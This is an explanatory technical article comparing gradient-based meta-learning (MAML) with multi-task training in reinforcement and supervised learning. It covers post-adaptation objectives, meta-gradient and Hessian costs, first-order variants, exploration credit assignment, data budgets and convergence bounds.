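# Gradient-based meta-learning (MAML) versus multi-task training: when optimising for performance after adaptation helps

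## Two objectives for learning from many tasks

Machine learning systems usually need a great deal of data to learn a task, and experience with related tasks may reduce that need. Multi-task training and meta-learning are two ways to use that experience. In multi-task training, engineers train one model on many tasks and aim for good average performance across them. In meta-learning, or "learning to learn", they train the model to learn further tasks quickly. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced the best-known gradient-based form of meta-learning, MAML, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. They aim to train the model "to be easy to fine-tune", where fine-tuning means continuing ordinary training on a new task from the parameters set by earlier training.

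MAML and multi-task training both produce a set of parameters from which a model can start learning the next task. Multi-task training is simpler and takes less compute, so MAML is worth using only if it gives a better starting point. Much of the evidence on whether it does comes from reinforcement learning.

### Tasks, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning an agent, such as the program that controls a simulated robot, acts in an environment step by step. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to its next state. The agent's policy, written $\pi_\theta(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for all its parameters. One run from a starting state to a fixed time limit is an episode, and the record of its states, actions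 and rewards is a trajectory, $\tau$. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less through a discount factor $\gamma$. Training looks for the parameters with the highest expected return:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The agent does not know how its environment moves from state to state, so it cannot calculate the gradient of $J$ directly. Policy-gradient methods estimate it from a batch of episodes run with the current policy, then shift $\theta$ so that the actions in high-return episodes become more probable and those in low-return episodes less probable. In its simplest form, the estimate averages $R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ over the batch, where $R(\tau)$ is the return of a trajectory. The estimate is noisy and holds only for the policy that produced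 the episodes, so each further gradient step needs new episodes.

In this literature, a task is one complete environment with its own rewards and dynamics. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing game in which the slipperiness of the track varies. The controls and screen stay the same, but the car responds differently, so each degree of slipperiness is a separate task. Researchers assume a distribution of such tasks, and during meta-training the model learns from tasks drawn from it. During meta-testing, the model adapts to each held-out task using a small amount of data, and researchers measure how well it then performs. Supervised learning fits the same scheme, with a set of labelled examples in place of an environment and negative loss in place of return. A task there might be to tell five kinds of animal apart after seeing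 one labelled picture of each.

### The two objectives side by side

Let $J_i(\theta)$ be the expected return of parameters $\theta$ on task $i$. The average objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_i\big[J_i(\theta)\big]$$

and the post-adaptation objective, for a single gradient step of size $\alpha$, is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_i\big[J_i\big(\theta+\alpha\nabla J_i(\theta)\big)\big]$$

The average objective measures how well a set of parameters performs across tasks without adaptation. Gao and Sener (2020), in *Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning*, call training on it domain randomised search (DRS), and others call it joint training. The post-adaptation objective measures how well the parameters perform on each task after a gradient step on that task. That step is the inner loop, and the search over starting parameters is the outer loop. The outer loop needs the meta-gradient,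 the gradient of the whole nested expression, which takes more computation than an ordinary policy gradient.

A short calculation shows where the two differ. For a small step size,

$$J_i\big(\theta+\alpha\nabla J_i(\theta)\big)\approx J_i(\theta)+\alpha\,\lVert\nabla J_i(\theta)\rVert^2$$

so the post-adaptation objective is roughly the average objective plus a bonus for steep slopes on the individual tasks. At the best point for the average objective the task gradients cancel out when averaged, but each of them may still be long or short, and their length makes no difference to the score. Under the post-adaptation objective it does, because a long gradient means that one step on that task brings a large gain. Finn and colleagues describe the same idea as making the losses of new tasks sensitive to the parameters. The approximation holds only while $\alpha$ is small. With a larger step the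 curvature of each task matters too, and a step along a steep slope can overshoot.

An engineer can fine-tune the parameters from either formula on a new task for as long as the budget allows. Gao and Sener prove, under smoothness assumptions, that training on the average objective also reduces the work left to do on a new task. Both are therefore methods for finding an initialisation, and DRS is a real alternative to MAML.

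### When no single policy can suit every task

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on a simulated two-legged "cheetah" that must run forwards or backwards, with the direction drawn at random for each task. The policy observes the cheetah's body but not the required direction. Suppose, for simplicity, that the return is the cheetah's average velocity in the required direction, so it is negative when the cheetah runs the other way. If $v(\theta)$ is the average forward velocity, the return is $v(\theta)$ on the forward task and $-v(\theta)$ on the backward task, which averages to zero for every policy. Running fast in either direction therefore scores the same as standing still, and standing still scores best if the return also penalises effort.

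The post-adaptation objective ranks these policies differently. One gradient step pushes the parameters along $\nabla v$ on the forward task and along $-\nabla v$ on the backward task, so the average return after the step is

$$\tfrac12\big[v(\theta+\alpha\nabla v)-v(\theta-\alpha\nabla v)\big]\approx\alpha\,\lVert\nabla v\rVert^2$$

The best starting parameters are now those from which a small change can make the cheetah run fast in either direction. Before the gradient step, the cheetah may do no better than if it stood still.

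This is task ambiguity. The observation does not reveal which task the agent faces, so no single policy can suit all the tasks without first gathering information. Running forwards or backwards is an extreme case. In a milder case from the same experiments, the cheetah has a target speed drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and the reward at each step is minus the distance between its speed and the target. The best fixed speed is 1, which misses the target by 0.5 on average and by 1 at worst. More training on the average objective will not reduce the average error, because the policy still has no information about the target speed.

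Ambiguity depends as much on what the agent can observe as on the tasks. Finn and colleagues included an "oracle" policy that received the direction or target speed as an extra input, so it did not have to compromise between tasks. Many studies of multi-task reinforcement learning supply this kind of label. Their policies therefore solve an easier problem than a DRS policy that gets no label, although both are often called "multi-task".

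In some sets of tasks, the model needs no task label because it can identify the task from its input. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) trained agents on Atari video games and point out that a single observation is enough to tell Breakout from Pong. A large enough network can in principle play each game with the right strategy, so optimising average performance across the games forces no compromise between them. The average may still be hard to optimise because the games compete for the same parameters, but MAML's inner loop doesn't obviously solve that problem.

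*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) examines how MAML behaves in supervised learning when the input alone determines the answer. Yin and colleagues call tasks mutually exclusive when no single model can solve all of them. Few-example image classification meets this condition only because researchers shuffle the labels. The same dog may be class 1 in one task and class 4 in the next, so the picture alone doesn't determine its label. Without shuffling, a model can learn one fixed classifier for all the training classes and ignore the examples that come with each task. Yin and colleagues found that MAML often converged to such solutions, in which the parameters barely change during the inner loop.

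Their clearest example is estimating an object's angle of rotation from a picture. Each object has its own reference position, which the model can work out from a few labelled pictures of it. If there are few training objects, the model can instead memorise their reference positions. It then does well in meta-training but fails on a new object, whose reference position it can only get from the labelled pictures. So the post-adaptation objective does not guarantee that a model learns to adapt. If the model can recognise each training task from the input alone, this objective can lead to much the same solution as the average objective.

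Gradient steps are only one way to deal with ambiguity. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, treat the identity of the task as a hidden part of the state. The best policy for such a problem depends on the history of what the agent has seen, since the history carries the clues. Two other families of methods build on this, and both appear beside MAML in experiments:

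- Recurrent meta-reinforcement learning uses a network with memory that takes in past actions and rewards and keeps its memory across episodes of the same task; the standard example is RL², from Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*.
- Context-based meta-reinforcement learning encodes recent experience into a variable that stands for the agent's best guess about the task, and feeds that variable to the policy; the standard example is PEARL, from Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*.

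In their original form, RL² and PEARL both adapt without changing the network's weights at test time. (Rakelly and colleagues count recurrent methods as context-based too, so the boundary between the families is loose.)

### Variations of a task and new tasks

The cheetah tasks differ only in target speed. An agent trained on many speeds already knows how to run, so when it meets a new one it only has to find out which speed the reward favours. Learning to open a window after practising block pushing is much harder. Researchers call both "adapting to a new task", which has caused much confusion. Here, a task variation is a change of goal, reward or physics within one kind of task, and a new task is a kind that training did not include. Mandi and colleagues make the same distinction and regard adapting to variations as inherently easier.

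Meta-World, a benchmark from Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, contains both. It has 50 manipulation skills for one simulated robot arm, among them reaching for a point, pushing a puck, opening a door and inserting a peg. Within each skill the positions of the object and the goal vary. Yu and colleagues call this parametric variation, since a few coordinates describe it completely; no such coordinates lead from pushing a puck to opening a window. They divided the benchmark into several splits:

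| Split | Training | Test | What the policy receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML1 | one skill, 50 positions | the same skill, 50 other positions | no goal position |
| ML10 | 10 skills | 5 other skills | no goal position, no skill label |
| ML45 | 45 skills | 5 other skills | no goal position, no skill label |
| MT10, MT50 | 10 or 50 skills | the same skills | goal position and skill label |

The "ML" splits are for meta-learning and the "MT" splits for multi-task learning. ML1 tests only variations, and it is highly ambiguous because the arm has to find the goal by trial and error. ML10 and ML45 test new tasks, where the agent has to work out what is rewarded and also produce behaviour it never practised.

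The new tasks still resemble the training tasks. Yu and colleagues chose training skills similar to the test skills, and all 50 skills use the same arm and table. They also varied the object positions so that skills overlap. In some arrangements, closing a drawer and pushing a block look almost identical. Without that variation, a network could memorise that an object in one spot is always a door and an object in another is always a drawer. A good score on ML10 is therefore evidence of transfer between related skills, but little evidence of transfer between, for instance, two Atari games.

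McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, the current version of the benchmark, report that current methods do better on ML1 than on ML10 and ML45. They also report that the reward functions were replaced in earlier releases without documentation, and that published scores on different versions are not comparable. When they reran the algorithms, RL² did much worse with the old rewards than with the new ones, while MAML's scores did not differ statistically. Two methods can be compared reliably only if the same researchers ran both on the same version.

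### Three places to measure

A researcher can fine-tune the starting parameters from each objective on a test task and compare them at three points. Zero-shot performance is the return before any adaptation. Performance after a few steps, which MAML optimises, is the return after perhaps one to five gradient updates. Performance after long fine-tuning is the return once the agent has had enough experience to learn the task thoroughly.

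With unlimited data, perfect optimisation and test tasks from the training distribution, the parameters that maximise the average objective have, by definition, the highest possible average zero-shot return. Likewise, maximising the one-step post-adaptation objective gives the highest possible average return after one update, provided that the test uses the same step size. Unless the two solutions tie, the ranking must therefore change between zero steps and one, so reporting only zero-shot scores favours DRS by construction, and reporting only scores after a single update favours MAML.

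The definitions don't show which starting point will be better after long fine-tuning, since neither objective includes a term for performance after the thousandth update. An early lead may vanish if both agents reach the same maximum performance, or reverse if one starting point leads to a poor policy that further updates do not easily escape.

In practice, the post-adaptation objective is harder to optimise and training budgets are finite, so MAML can perform worse than multi-task training even after one adaptation step. Gao and Sener compared MAML with DRS on eight simulated environments, after zero to five updates and at several stages of meta-training. In two environments, the cheetah with random target speeds and ML10, MAML did better only with larger amounts of training data and after at least one update. In most of the others, DRS was as good or better. Which objective does better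 can therefore depend on the amount of meta-training as well as the number of updates before evaluation.

The adaptation gap, the improvement from the starting parameters to the adapted ones, is a poor substitute for measuring performance before and after adaptation. If one agent's return rises from 10 to 50 and another's rises from 45 to 55, the first has four times the gap but performs worse at both points. A large gap shows that adaptation has an effect, but it can result from a weak start.

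Studies also differ widely in what they count as adaptation. Finn and colleagues used 20 episodes of 200 time steps, or 4,000 steps of experience, for each gradient update in most of their running experiments. Mandi and colleagues fine-tuned for 2 million steps on each unseen level of a platform game, as much experience as 500 of those updates, and for 100,000 steps on each unseen Atari game. RL² and PEARL make no gradient updates at test time, so a comparison across families of methods has to count experience instead. McLean and colleagues, for example, allow MAML and RL² ten episodes on each test task before scoring them.

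## What the inner loop costs in gradients and data

MAML needs more computation and experience during meta-training than multi-task training because every update to the starting parameters includes an adaptation step on each task. Differentiating through that step adds computation, and running the adapted policies requires additional experience.

### One update, step by step

In reinforcement learning, Finn and colleagues build one MAML update from five steps:

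1. Draw a batch of $M$ tasks.
2. On each task, run the starting policy $\pi_\theta$ for $N$ episodes.
3. Use those episodes to estimate $\nabla J_i(\theta)$, and compute the adapted parameters $\theta_i'=\theta+\alpha\nabla J_i(\theta)$.
4. On each task, run the adapted policy $\pi_{\theta_i'}$ for another $N$ episodes.
5. Use the new episodes to estimate how the return of each adapted policy depends on $\theta$, add up the results over the tasks, and move $\theta$ in the direction that raises the total.

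The program then discards the adapted parameters and starts again from the new $\theta$ with new tasks. In reinforcement learning, step 4 cannot reuse the episodes from step 2 because they come from a different policy. In supervised learning, step 4 needs only more labelled examples of the same task.

In their experiments, Finn and colleagues used the simplest policy-gradient estimate for the inner loop, with a step size of 0.1. For the outer loop they used TRPO (trust-region policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can change the policy's action probabilities. They trained with one inner step and up to 500 outer updates. At test time they took several steps, and found that halving the step size after the first step worked better.

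### The meta-gradient

Step 5 needs the gradient of $J_i(\theta_i')$ with respect to $\theta$, not $\theta_i'$. Suppose the starting parameters move by a small amount $\delta$. The inner gradient then changes by about $\nabla^2 J_i(\theta)\,\delta$, where $\nabla^2 J_i$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the return curves. So the adapted parameters move by $(I+\alpha\nabla^2 J_i(\theta))\,\delta$, and the return after adaptation changes by the dot product of that movement with $\nabla J_i(\theta_i')$. Since the Hessian is symmetric, this gives

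$$\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta_i')=\big(I+\alpha\nabla^2 J_i(\theta)\big)\,\nabla J_i(\theta_i')$$

The vector on the right is an ordinary policy gradient, taken at the adapted parameters. The matrix in front of it accounts for how the inner step changes with the starting point.

A model with $d$ parameters has a Hessian with $d^2$ entries. The policies of Finn and colleagues had two hidden layers of 100 units, so the weights between those layers alone number 10,000 and their part of the Hessian has 100 million entries. But the formula only needs the Hessian multiplied by one vector, $v=\nabla J_i(\theta_i')$, and there are two cheap ways to get that product. One is to compute the number $\nabla J_i(\theta)\cdot v$, hold $v$ constant, and differentiate again. The result is exactly $\nabla^2 J_i(\theta)\,v$, at the price of an extra backward pass through the network. The other is to compare two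 ordinary gradients at nearby points:

$$\nabla^2 J_i(\theta)\,v\approx\frac{\nabla J_i(\theta+\delta v)-\nabla J_i(\theta-\delta v)}{2\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is now a small number. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2019), in *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, built a variant on this comparison, which they call Hessian-free MAML. They proved that it keeps the convergence guarantees of full MAML, while its cost per update grows in proportion to $d$.

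With $K$ inner steps, the parameters pass through $\theta_0=\theta,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$, and the meta-gradient gains one matrix per step:

$$\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta_K)=\big(I+\alpha\nabla^2 J_i(\theta_0)\big)\cdots\big(I+\alpha\nabla^2 J_i(\theta_{K-1})\big)\,\nabla J_i(\theta_K)$$

The program must calculate $K$ Hessian-vector products, starting from the last step, and store or recompute the intermediate results of every step. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, therefore consider MAML a poor match for problems that need many adaptation steps. The same overhead arises when language models are trained to update their weights at test time.

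### First-order MAML and Reptile

First-order MAML (FOMAML) leaves out the matrix and updates $\theta$ with $\nabla J_i(\theta_i')$ alone. It still runs the whole inner loop and evaluates the gradient at the adapted parameters. It ignores only how the starting point affects the size and direction of the inner step.

Finn and colleagues compared full MAML with FOMAML, which leaves out the second derivatives, on MiniImagenet, a benchmark of small photographs. The model had to tell five classes apart after seeing one labelled picture of each. FOMAML reached 48.07% accuracy and full MAML 48.70%, a difference well within the confidence intervals of nearly two points either way. Leaving out the second derivatives made the network computation about 33% faster. They suggest that networks like theirs, built from rectified linear units, are close to linear over short distances, which would make the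 second derivatives small.

The approximation can reduce accuracy more on other tests. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, Nichol and colleagues report 89.4% accuracy for FOMAML and 95.8% for MAML at telling 20 characters apart after one example of each. They used the same settings for both, which may have favoured MAML. In reinforcement learning, FOMAML is also likely to save a smaller share of the total time, since it needs as many simulator episodes as MAML.

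For small $\alpha$, a Taylor expansion shows what FOMAML drops:

$$\text{MAML: }\nabla J_i+2\alpha\,\nabla^2 J_i\nabla J_i\qquad\qquad\text{FOMAML: }\nabla J_i+\alpha\,\nabla^2 J_i\nabla J_i$$

The term $2\alpha\,\nabla^2 J_i\nabla J_i$ is the gradient of $\alpha\lVert\nabla J_i\rVert^2$, the reward for large gradients that distinguishes the post-adaptation objective from the average objective. FOMAML therefore keeps half of this reward.

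Nichol and colleagues' Reptile is simpler still. It takes several ordinary gradient steps on one task to reach parameters $\tilde\theta$, then moves the starting point part of the way towards them: $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\epsilon(\tilde\theta-\theta)$. It has no outer gradient, so it needs no separate data for one. With a single inner step, Reptile is the same as training on the average objective. With more steps, the later gradients are computed at shifted parameters and so carry some information about curvature. Nichol and colleagues found that, for the same number of data batches, the weights that MAML, FOMAML and Reptile put on the bonus relative to the average objective are in the ratio 4:2:1.

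Their expansion also accounts for gradient noise. When each step uses a different batch of data from the task, the bonus becomes the dot product of gradients from two batches instead of the squared length of one gradient. This bonus favours starting points where a step that helps on one batch also helps on the other, which may explain why FOMAML did much worse when its outer-gradient batch overlapped with the inner-loop batches. Skipping the second derivatives saves computation, but FOMAML still needs separate data for the outer loop.

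The dropped term can change where training ends up, as a small example shows. The example has one parameter, $\theta$, and two equally likely tasks with returns $-\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $-2(\theta-1)^2$. The first task is shallow with its optimum at 0, and the second is steep with its optimum at 1. With an inner step size of 0.2, one step closes 20% of the distance to the optimum on the shallow task and 80% on the steep one.

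| Method | Where $\theta$ settles | Average loss after one inner step |
|---|---|---|
| Average objective | 0.8 | 0.104 |
| FOMAML | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| MAML | 0.2 | 0.032 |

The average objective puts the start near the steep task's optimum, because errors on that task raise the loss more. MAML puts it near the shallow task's optimum, because the inner step will correct most of the error on the steep task. FOMAML puts it halfway between the two. If both tasks were equally steep, all three would settle at 0.5. In a more general analysis, Fallah and colleagues find that MAML's solution lies closer to the tasks that gradient descent solves slowly. They also prove that the guarantee for FOMAML has a floor that more data does not remove. The length of the meta-gradient might not fall below an amount proportional to $\alpha\sigma$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the gradients of different tasks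 disagree.

Nichol and colleagues also tried Reptile in reinforcement learning and got negative results, which they put down to joint training being a strong baseline.

### When the starting policy collects its own data

In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised learning, the starting parameters affect the inner loop's data, because the starting policy produces the episodes from which it then adapts. For example, a ball may be in a square room where only one corner gives a reward, and the corner differs from task to task. If the starting policy never reaches a corner, every episode has a return of zero and the inner gradient contains no information. *ES-MAML* describes a good starting policy for this problem as one that travels in a circle and so finds out which corner gives the reward. This policy gets little reward itself but is useful because of the data it collects.

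Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, argue that MAML's update does not give the starting policy credit for this. They write the objective as an average over both sets of episodes, $\bar\tau$ from the starting policy and $\tau$ from the adapted policy, and differentiate it with the product rule. The result is an estimate with two terms:

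$$R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta'}(\tau)\;+\;R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\bar\tau)$$

The term with $\pi_{\theta'}$ is the original MAML update. The term with $\pi_\theta$ makes the starting policy's episodes more probable when the *adapted* policy gets a high return, regardless of the starting policy's own return. Stadie and colleagues call the method E-MAML, where E stands for exploration.

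Stadie and colleagues tested E-MAML on a set of mazes and on Krazy World, a grid in which the meaning of the coloured tiles changes from task to task. In Krazy World, E-MAML learned faster than MAML, though MAML eventually reached a comparable score. In the mazes, E-MAML also did better than MAML, but recurrent methods beat both. Stadie and colleagues say it remains an open question whether the term E-MAML adds to MAML's gradient works by encouraging exploration. The term also has a weakness, since it gives the same credit to everything the starting policy did. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the original MAML does not learn a good exploration strategy, and that E-MAML does better but struggles to assign credit to individual actions.

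Fallah, Mokhtari and colleagues (2020), in *On the Convergence Theory of Debiased Model-Agnostic Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar term from the definition of the objective. The formula $J_i(\theta+\alpha\nabla J_i(\theta))$ assumes that the agent adapts with the exact gradient, whereas in practice it adapts with an estimate from a few episodes. If the objective is the expected return after such a *sampled* step, its gradient must include

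$$J_i(\theta_i')\sum_{\tau\in D_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)$$

where $D_i$ is the batch of episodes used to adapt. MAML with exact adaptation and MAML with sampled adaptation are thus two slightly different problems, and only the sampled version needs this term.

Fallah and colleagues compared their method, SG-MRL, with MAML on simulated robots, using first-order versions of both. When a cheetah robot had to run forwards or backwards, SG-MRL earned a reward of about 580 after one adaptation step, and MAML earned about 466. When the cheetah had to run at a target speed, the two methods performed nearly the same, with MAML slightly ahead after three steps. These results are averages over four random seeds. SG-MRL's extra term made training at most 5% longer, and its benefit in these tests depended on the problem.

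### Bias and variance

A MAML program also has to estimate the Hessian from episodes. For one episode, write $g_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ and let $R_t$ be the discounted reward from time $t$ onwards. An unbiased estimate of the Hessian is

$$\Big(\sum_t R_t\,g_t\Big)\Big(\sum_u g_u\Big)^{\!\top}+\sum_t R_t\,\nabla_\theta^2\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

The product of two sums accounts for how a change in $\theta$ changes which episodes occur. The remaining sum treats the episodes as fixed. Differentiating the usual policy-gradient loss twice with automatic differentiation gives only the remaining sum, because the software treats the sampled actions as fixed data. The resulting Hessian estimate is biased because it omits the starting policy's effect on which data are collected.

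DiCE, the "infinitely differentiable Monte Carlo estimator", fixes this by multiplying each reward by a factor that always equals 1 but has the right derivatives. The software can then differentiate repeatedly and still get the correct result on average. The drawback is high variance, because in an episode of 200 steps the product of the two sums pairs every action with every other, which makes 40,000 noisy terms.

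ProMP (proximal meta-policy search) keeps only some of those terms. Its inner objective, as set out in *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_o}(a_t|s_t)}\,A(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $\theta_o$ are the parameters that collected the data and $A$ measures how much better an action was than the policy's average. Differentiating this twice gives the pairs in which an action meets itself, about 200 per episode, and leaves out the pairs of different actions. The estimate has some bias but much less noise. For the outer loop, ProMP takes the clipped objective of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which lets it take several steps on the same episodes, and adds a penalty for moving too far from the policy that collected the data.

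Whether bias or variance does more harm is an empirical question. *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) compares the methods on the four-corner room with three adaptation steps. MAML and E-MAML learned quickly at first and then became unstable. DiCE, combined with TRPO, generally did worse than the others. FOMAML and ProMP did slightly worse than the paper's own estimator, which was also the most stable. This is a small problem, but on it the low-variance methods did better than DiCE, even though DiCE is unbiased. *Biased Gradient Estimate with Drastic Variance Reduction for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also accepts bias to reduce variance.

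Another option is to avoid derivatives. *ES-MAML* (2019) uses evolution strategies, which randomly perturb the starting parameters, score each perturbation by its performance after adaptation, and move towards those that scored well. This gives the starting policy credit for collecting useful data without any special term. With 20 episodes for adaptation, the method learned to explore the four-corner room and find the right corner.

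*MAME* (2019) points out that a single starting policy has to explore and also lie within one or a few gradient steps of good behaviour on every task. This constraint applies to all of these methods, whichever estimator they use.

### What the Hessian costs in episodes

Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon (2026), in *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, measured how much data an accurate Hessian needs. Several agents, each in its own environment, learn a common starting policy by exchanging parameters but not episodes. Each environment corresponds to a task, and the objective is MAML's with one exact inner step. Each agent draws three separate batches of episodes: one for the inner step, one for the Hessian and one, from the adapted policy, for the outer gradient. Because the Hessian has its own batch, its noise averages out, leaving only the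 bias from the inner step.

They compared this with FOMAML, which drops the Hessian. They call it Hessian-free, a name that Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar gave to a different method based on finite differences. Beikmohammadi and colleagues proved that FOMAML generally stops at points where the meta-gradient is of order $\alpha$ rather than zero. This error vanishes if all tasks have the same curvature at the stopping point, as it would in the two-task example above if both tasks were equally steep.

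Their first experiment had eight agents on a 5 × 5 grid, each with its own goal. After one step of adaptation, the version with the Hessian scored 0.79, FOMAML 0.73 and a policy trained on the average objective 0.68. A random policy scored 0.24. But each update used 30 episodes per agent with the Hessian and 20 with FOMAML. After 8,000 episodes per agent, FOMAML was slightly ahead, at 0.73 against 0.71.

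In the second experiment the policy was a small neural network with 360 parameters, and the Hessian needed far more data. With 10 episodes each for the inner step and the outer gradient, training failed at every Hessian batch size up to 200 episodes. With 1,000 episodes for the Hessian, six of ten runs trained well, but the median return was 1.51, below FOMAML's 1.73. Each update then used 1,020 episodes, compared with 20 for FOMAML. The experiments are small and do not show what a large policy would need, but they are a good reason to use FOMAML by default in reinforcement learning.

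### A data budget

According to the appendix of the 2017 paper, Finn and colleagues used 40 tasks per update in the running experiments and 20 in a simpler navigation problem. With their usual 20 episodes of 200 steps per task, one batch of experience in the running experiments takes $40\times20\times200=160{,}000$ simulator steps, not counting any separate batch for the Hessian.

An update on the average objective needs one such batch. MAML with one inner step needs two, one before adaptation and one after. Each further inner step needs another, since the policy has changed. If $H$ is the length of an episode, an update with $K$ inner steps takes $(K+1)\,MNH$ simulator steps:

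| Inner steps | Batches per update | Simulator steps per update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average objective) | 1 | 160,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 320,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 640,000 |
| 5 | 6 | 960,000 |

MAML with one inner step uses 160 million simulator steps over 500 updates, compared with 80 million for the average objective. For the four-legged "ant" that runs forwards or backwards, Finn and colleagues collected 40 episodes per gradient step, which doubles both step counts.

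A fair comparison gives both methods the same total experience. Multi-task training can then make $K+1$ times as many updates, or use $K+1$ times as many episodes per update, with the second option cutting the random error of its gradient by a factor of about $\sqrt{K+1}$. Gao and Sener equalised simulator steps when they compared MAML with DRS. ProMP's reuse of episodes does not remove multi-task training's advantage, because multi-task training with PPO can reuse its episodes too.

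The split also matters in supervised learning. With $2N$ examples per task, training on the average objective uses all of them for its gradient, while MAML usually uses $N$ for the inner step and the other $N$ for the outer loop.

### Bounds on the amount of data

Theorists measure the same overhead by how much data is enough to reach an $\epsilon$-stationary point, where the expected length of the objective's gradient is at most $\epsilon$. They usually cannot guarantee more for neural networks, because the objective may have many local optima. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the average objective needs at most on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ samples. For MAML, a 2019 analysis by Fallah and colleagues gives a bound on the order of $1/\epsilon^6$. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore multiplies the first bound by 16 and the second by 64.

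The larger exponent comes from the inner loop. MAML needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ updates, and each update needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ tasks to average out differences between tasks. Training on the average objective could need only a few samples from each task. MAML has to estimate each task's inner step accurately, because an error in $\theta_i'$ biases the outer gradient, and averaging over more tasks does not remove the bias. In this analysis the bias shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of inner samples, so each task needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples. The total is therefore about $1/\epsilon^6$ samples.

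Both figures are upper bounds. Under certain assumptions this much data is enough, but MAML may need less. A bound can also depend a lot on how it is proved, as Beikmohammadi and colleagues show for MAML in reinforcement learning. They state their result for the squared length of the gradient. In terms of $\epsilon$ as defined here, their basic bound is also $1/\epsilon^6$ episodes per agent. They then use the fact that the sampled inner steps scatter evenly around the exact one, so most of the error cancels in the average. This lowers the bound to $1/\epsilon^5$, and the only change to the algorithm is the size of the inner batch.

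For sampled adaptation, Fallah and colleagues obtained a bound of order $1/\epsilon^4$ in 2020, the same exponent as for the average objective. The extra term that credits the starting policy makes their estimate unbiased, so the inner batch can stay small. But the bound has large constants. One contains the square of the number of time steps in the inner batch, which is 16 million for 20 episodes of 200 steps. This constant also grows exponentially with the number of inner gradient steps, which forces the outer loop to take smaller steps.

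The 2019 analysis requires losses with continuous second derivatives, which rules out ReLU networks. It also assumes that the data do not depend on the parameters, so its $1/\epsilon^6$ bound does not extend to reinforcement learning without further proof.

A small gradient is weak evidence of good performance, because it may occur at a poor local optimum. The two bounds also concern gradients of different functions, so reaching the same $\epsilon$ on both does not mean that the two starting points are equally good. The bounds cover only optimisation error, the loss caused by finite data and imperfect training. They omit modelling error, the loss that would remain at the best possible solution of each objective, which is where MAML has its advantage.

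## What solvable cases and theorems show

How much modelling error MAML removes depends on the tasks. In a few simple models, researchers can derive the best starting point for each objective and calculate how much MAML gains. These models are far simpler than a robot's policy, but they show which features of the tasks matter.

Losses are easier to work with than returns here, so let $L_i=-J_i$. The expansion of the post-adaptation objective then becomes

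$$L_i\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)\big)\approx L_i(\theta)-\alpha\,\lVert\nabla L_i(\theta)\rVert^2$$

The term that favours large gradients lowers the loss. In linear regression, the loss after a gradient step has an exact formula, so no approximation is needed.

### Exact starting points in linear regression

Gao and Sener analyse tasks in which a model predicts a number $y$ from a vector of inputs $x$. In task $i$ the true relation is $y=\theta_i^\top x$ plus noise, and the loss is half the squared error. Apart from a constant,

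$$L_i(\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_i)^\top Q_i\,(\theta-\theta_i)$$

where $Q_i$ is the average of $xx^\top$. This matrix is also the Hessian, so it measures how steeply the loss rises away from the task's optimum $\theta_i$. One gradient step multiplies the error $\theta-\theta_i$ by $I-\alpha Q_i$. The loss after the step is therefore another quadratic with the same optimum, but with curvature $(I-\alpha Q_i)Q_i(I-\alpha Q_i)$ instead of $Q_i$.

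Both objectives are now averages of quadratics, and the minimum of such an average is a weighted mean of the task optima:

$$\theta^*_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}[Q_i]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[Q_i\theta_i]$$

$$\theta^*_{\text{MAML}}=\mathbb{E}[S_i]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[S_i\theta_i],\qquad S_i=(I-\alpha Q_i)Q_i(I-\alpha Q_i)$$

The average objective weights each task by its curvature, while MAML weights it by the curvature that remains after one adaptation step. This explains why MAML's starting point was close to the shallow task in the earlier two-task example.

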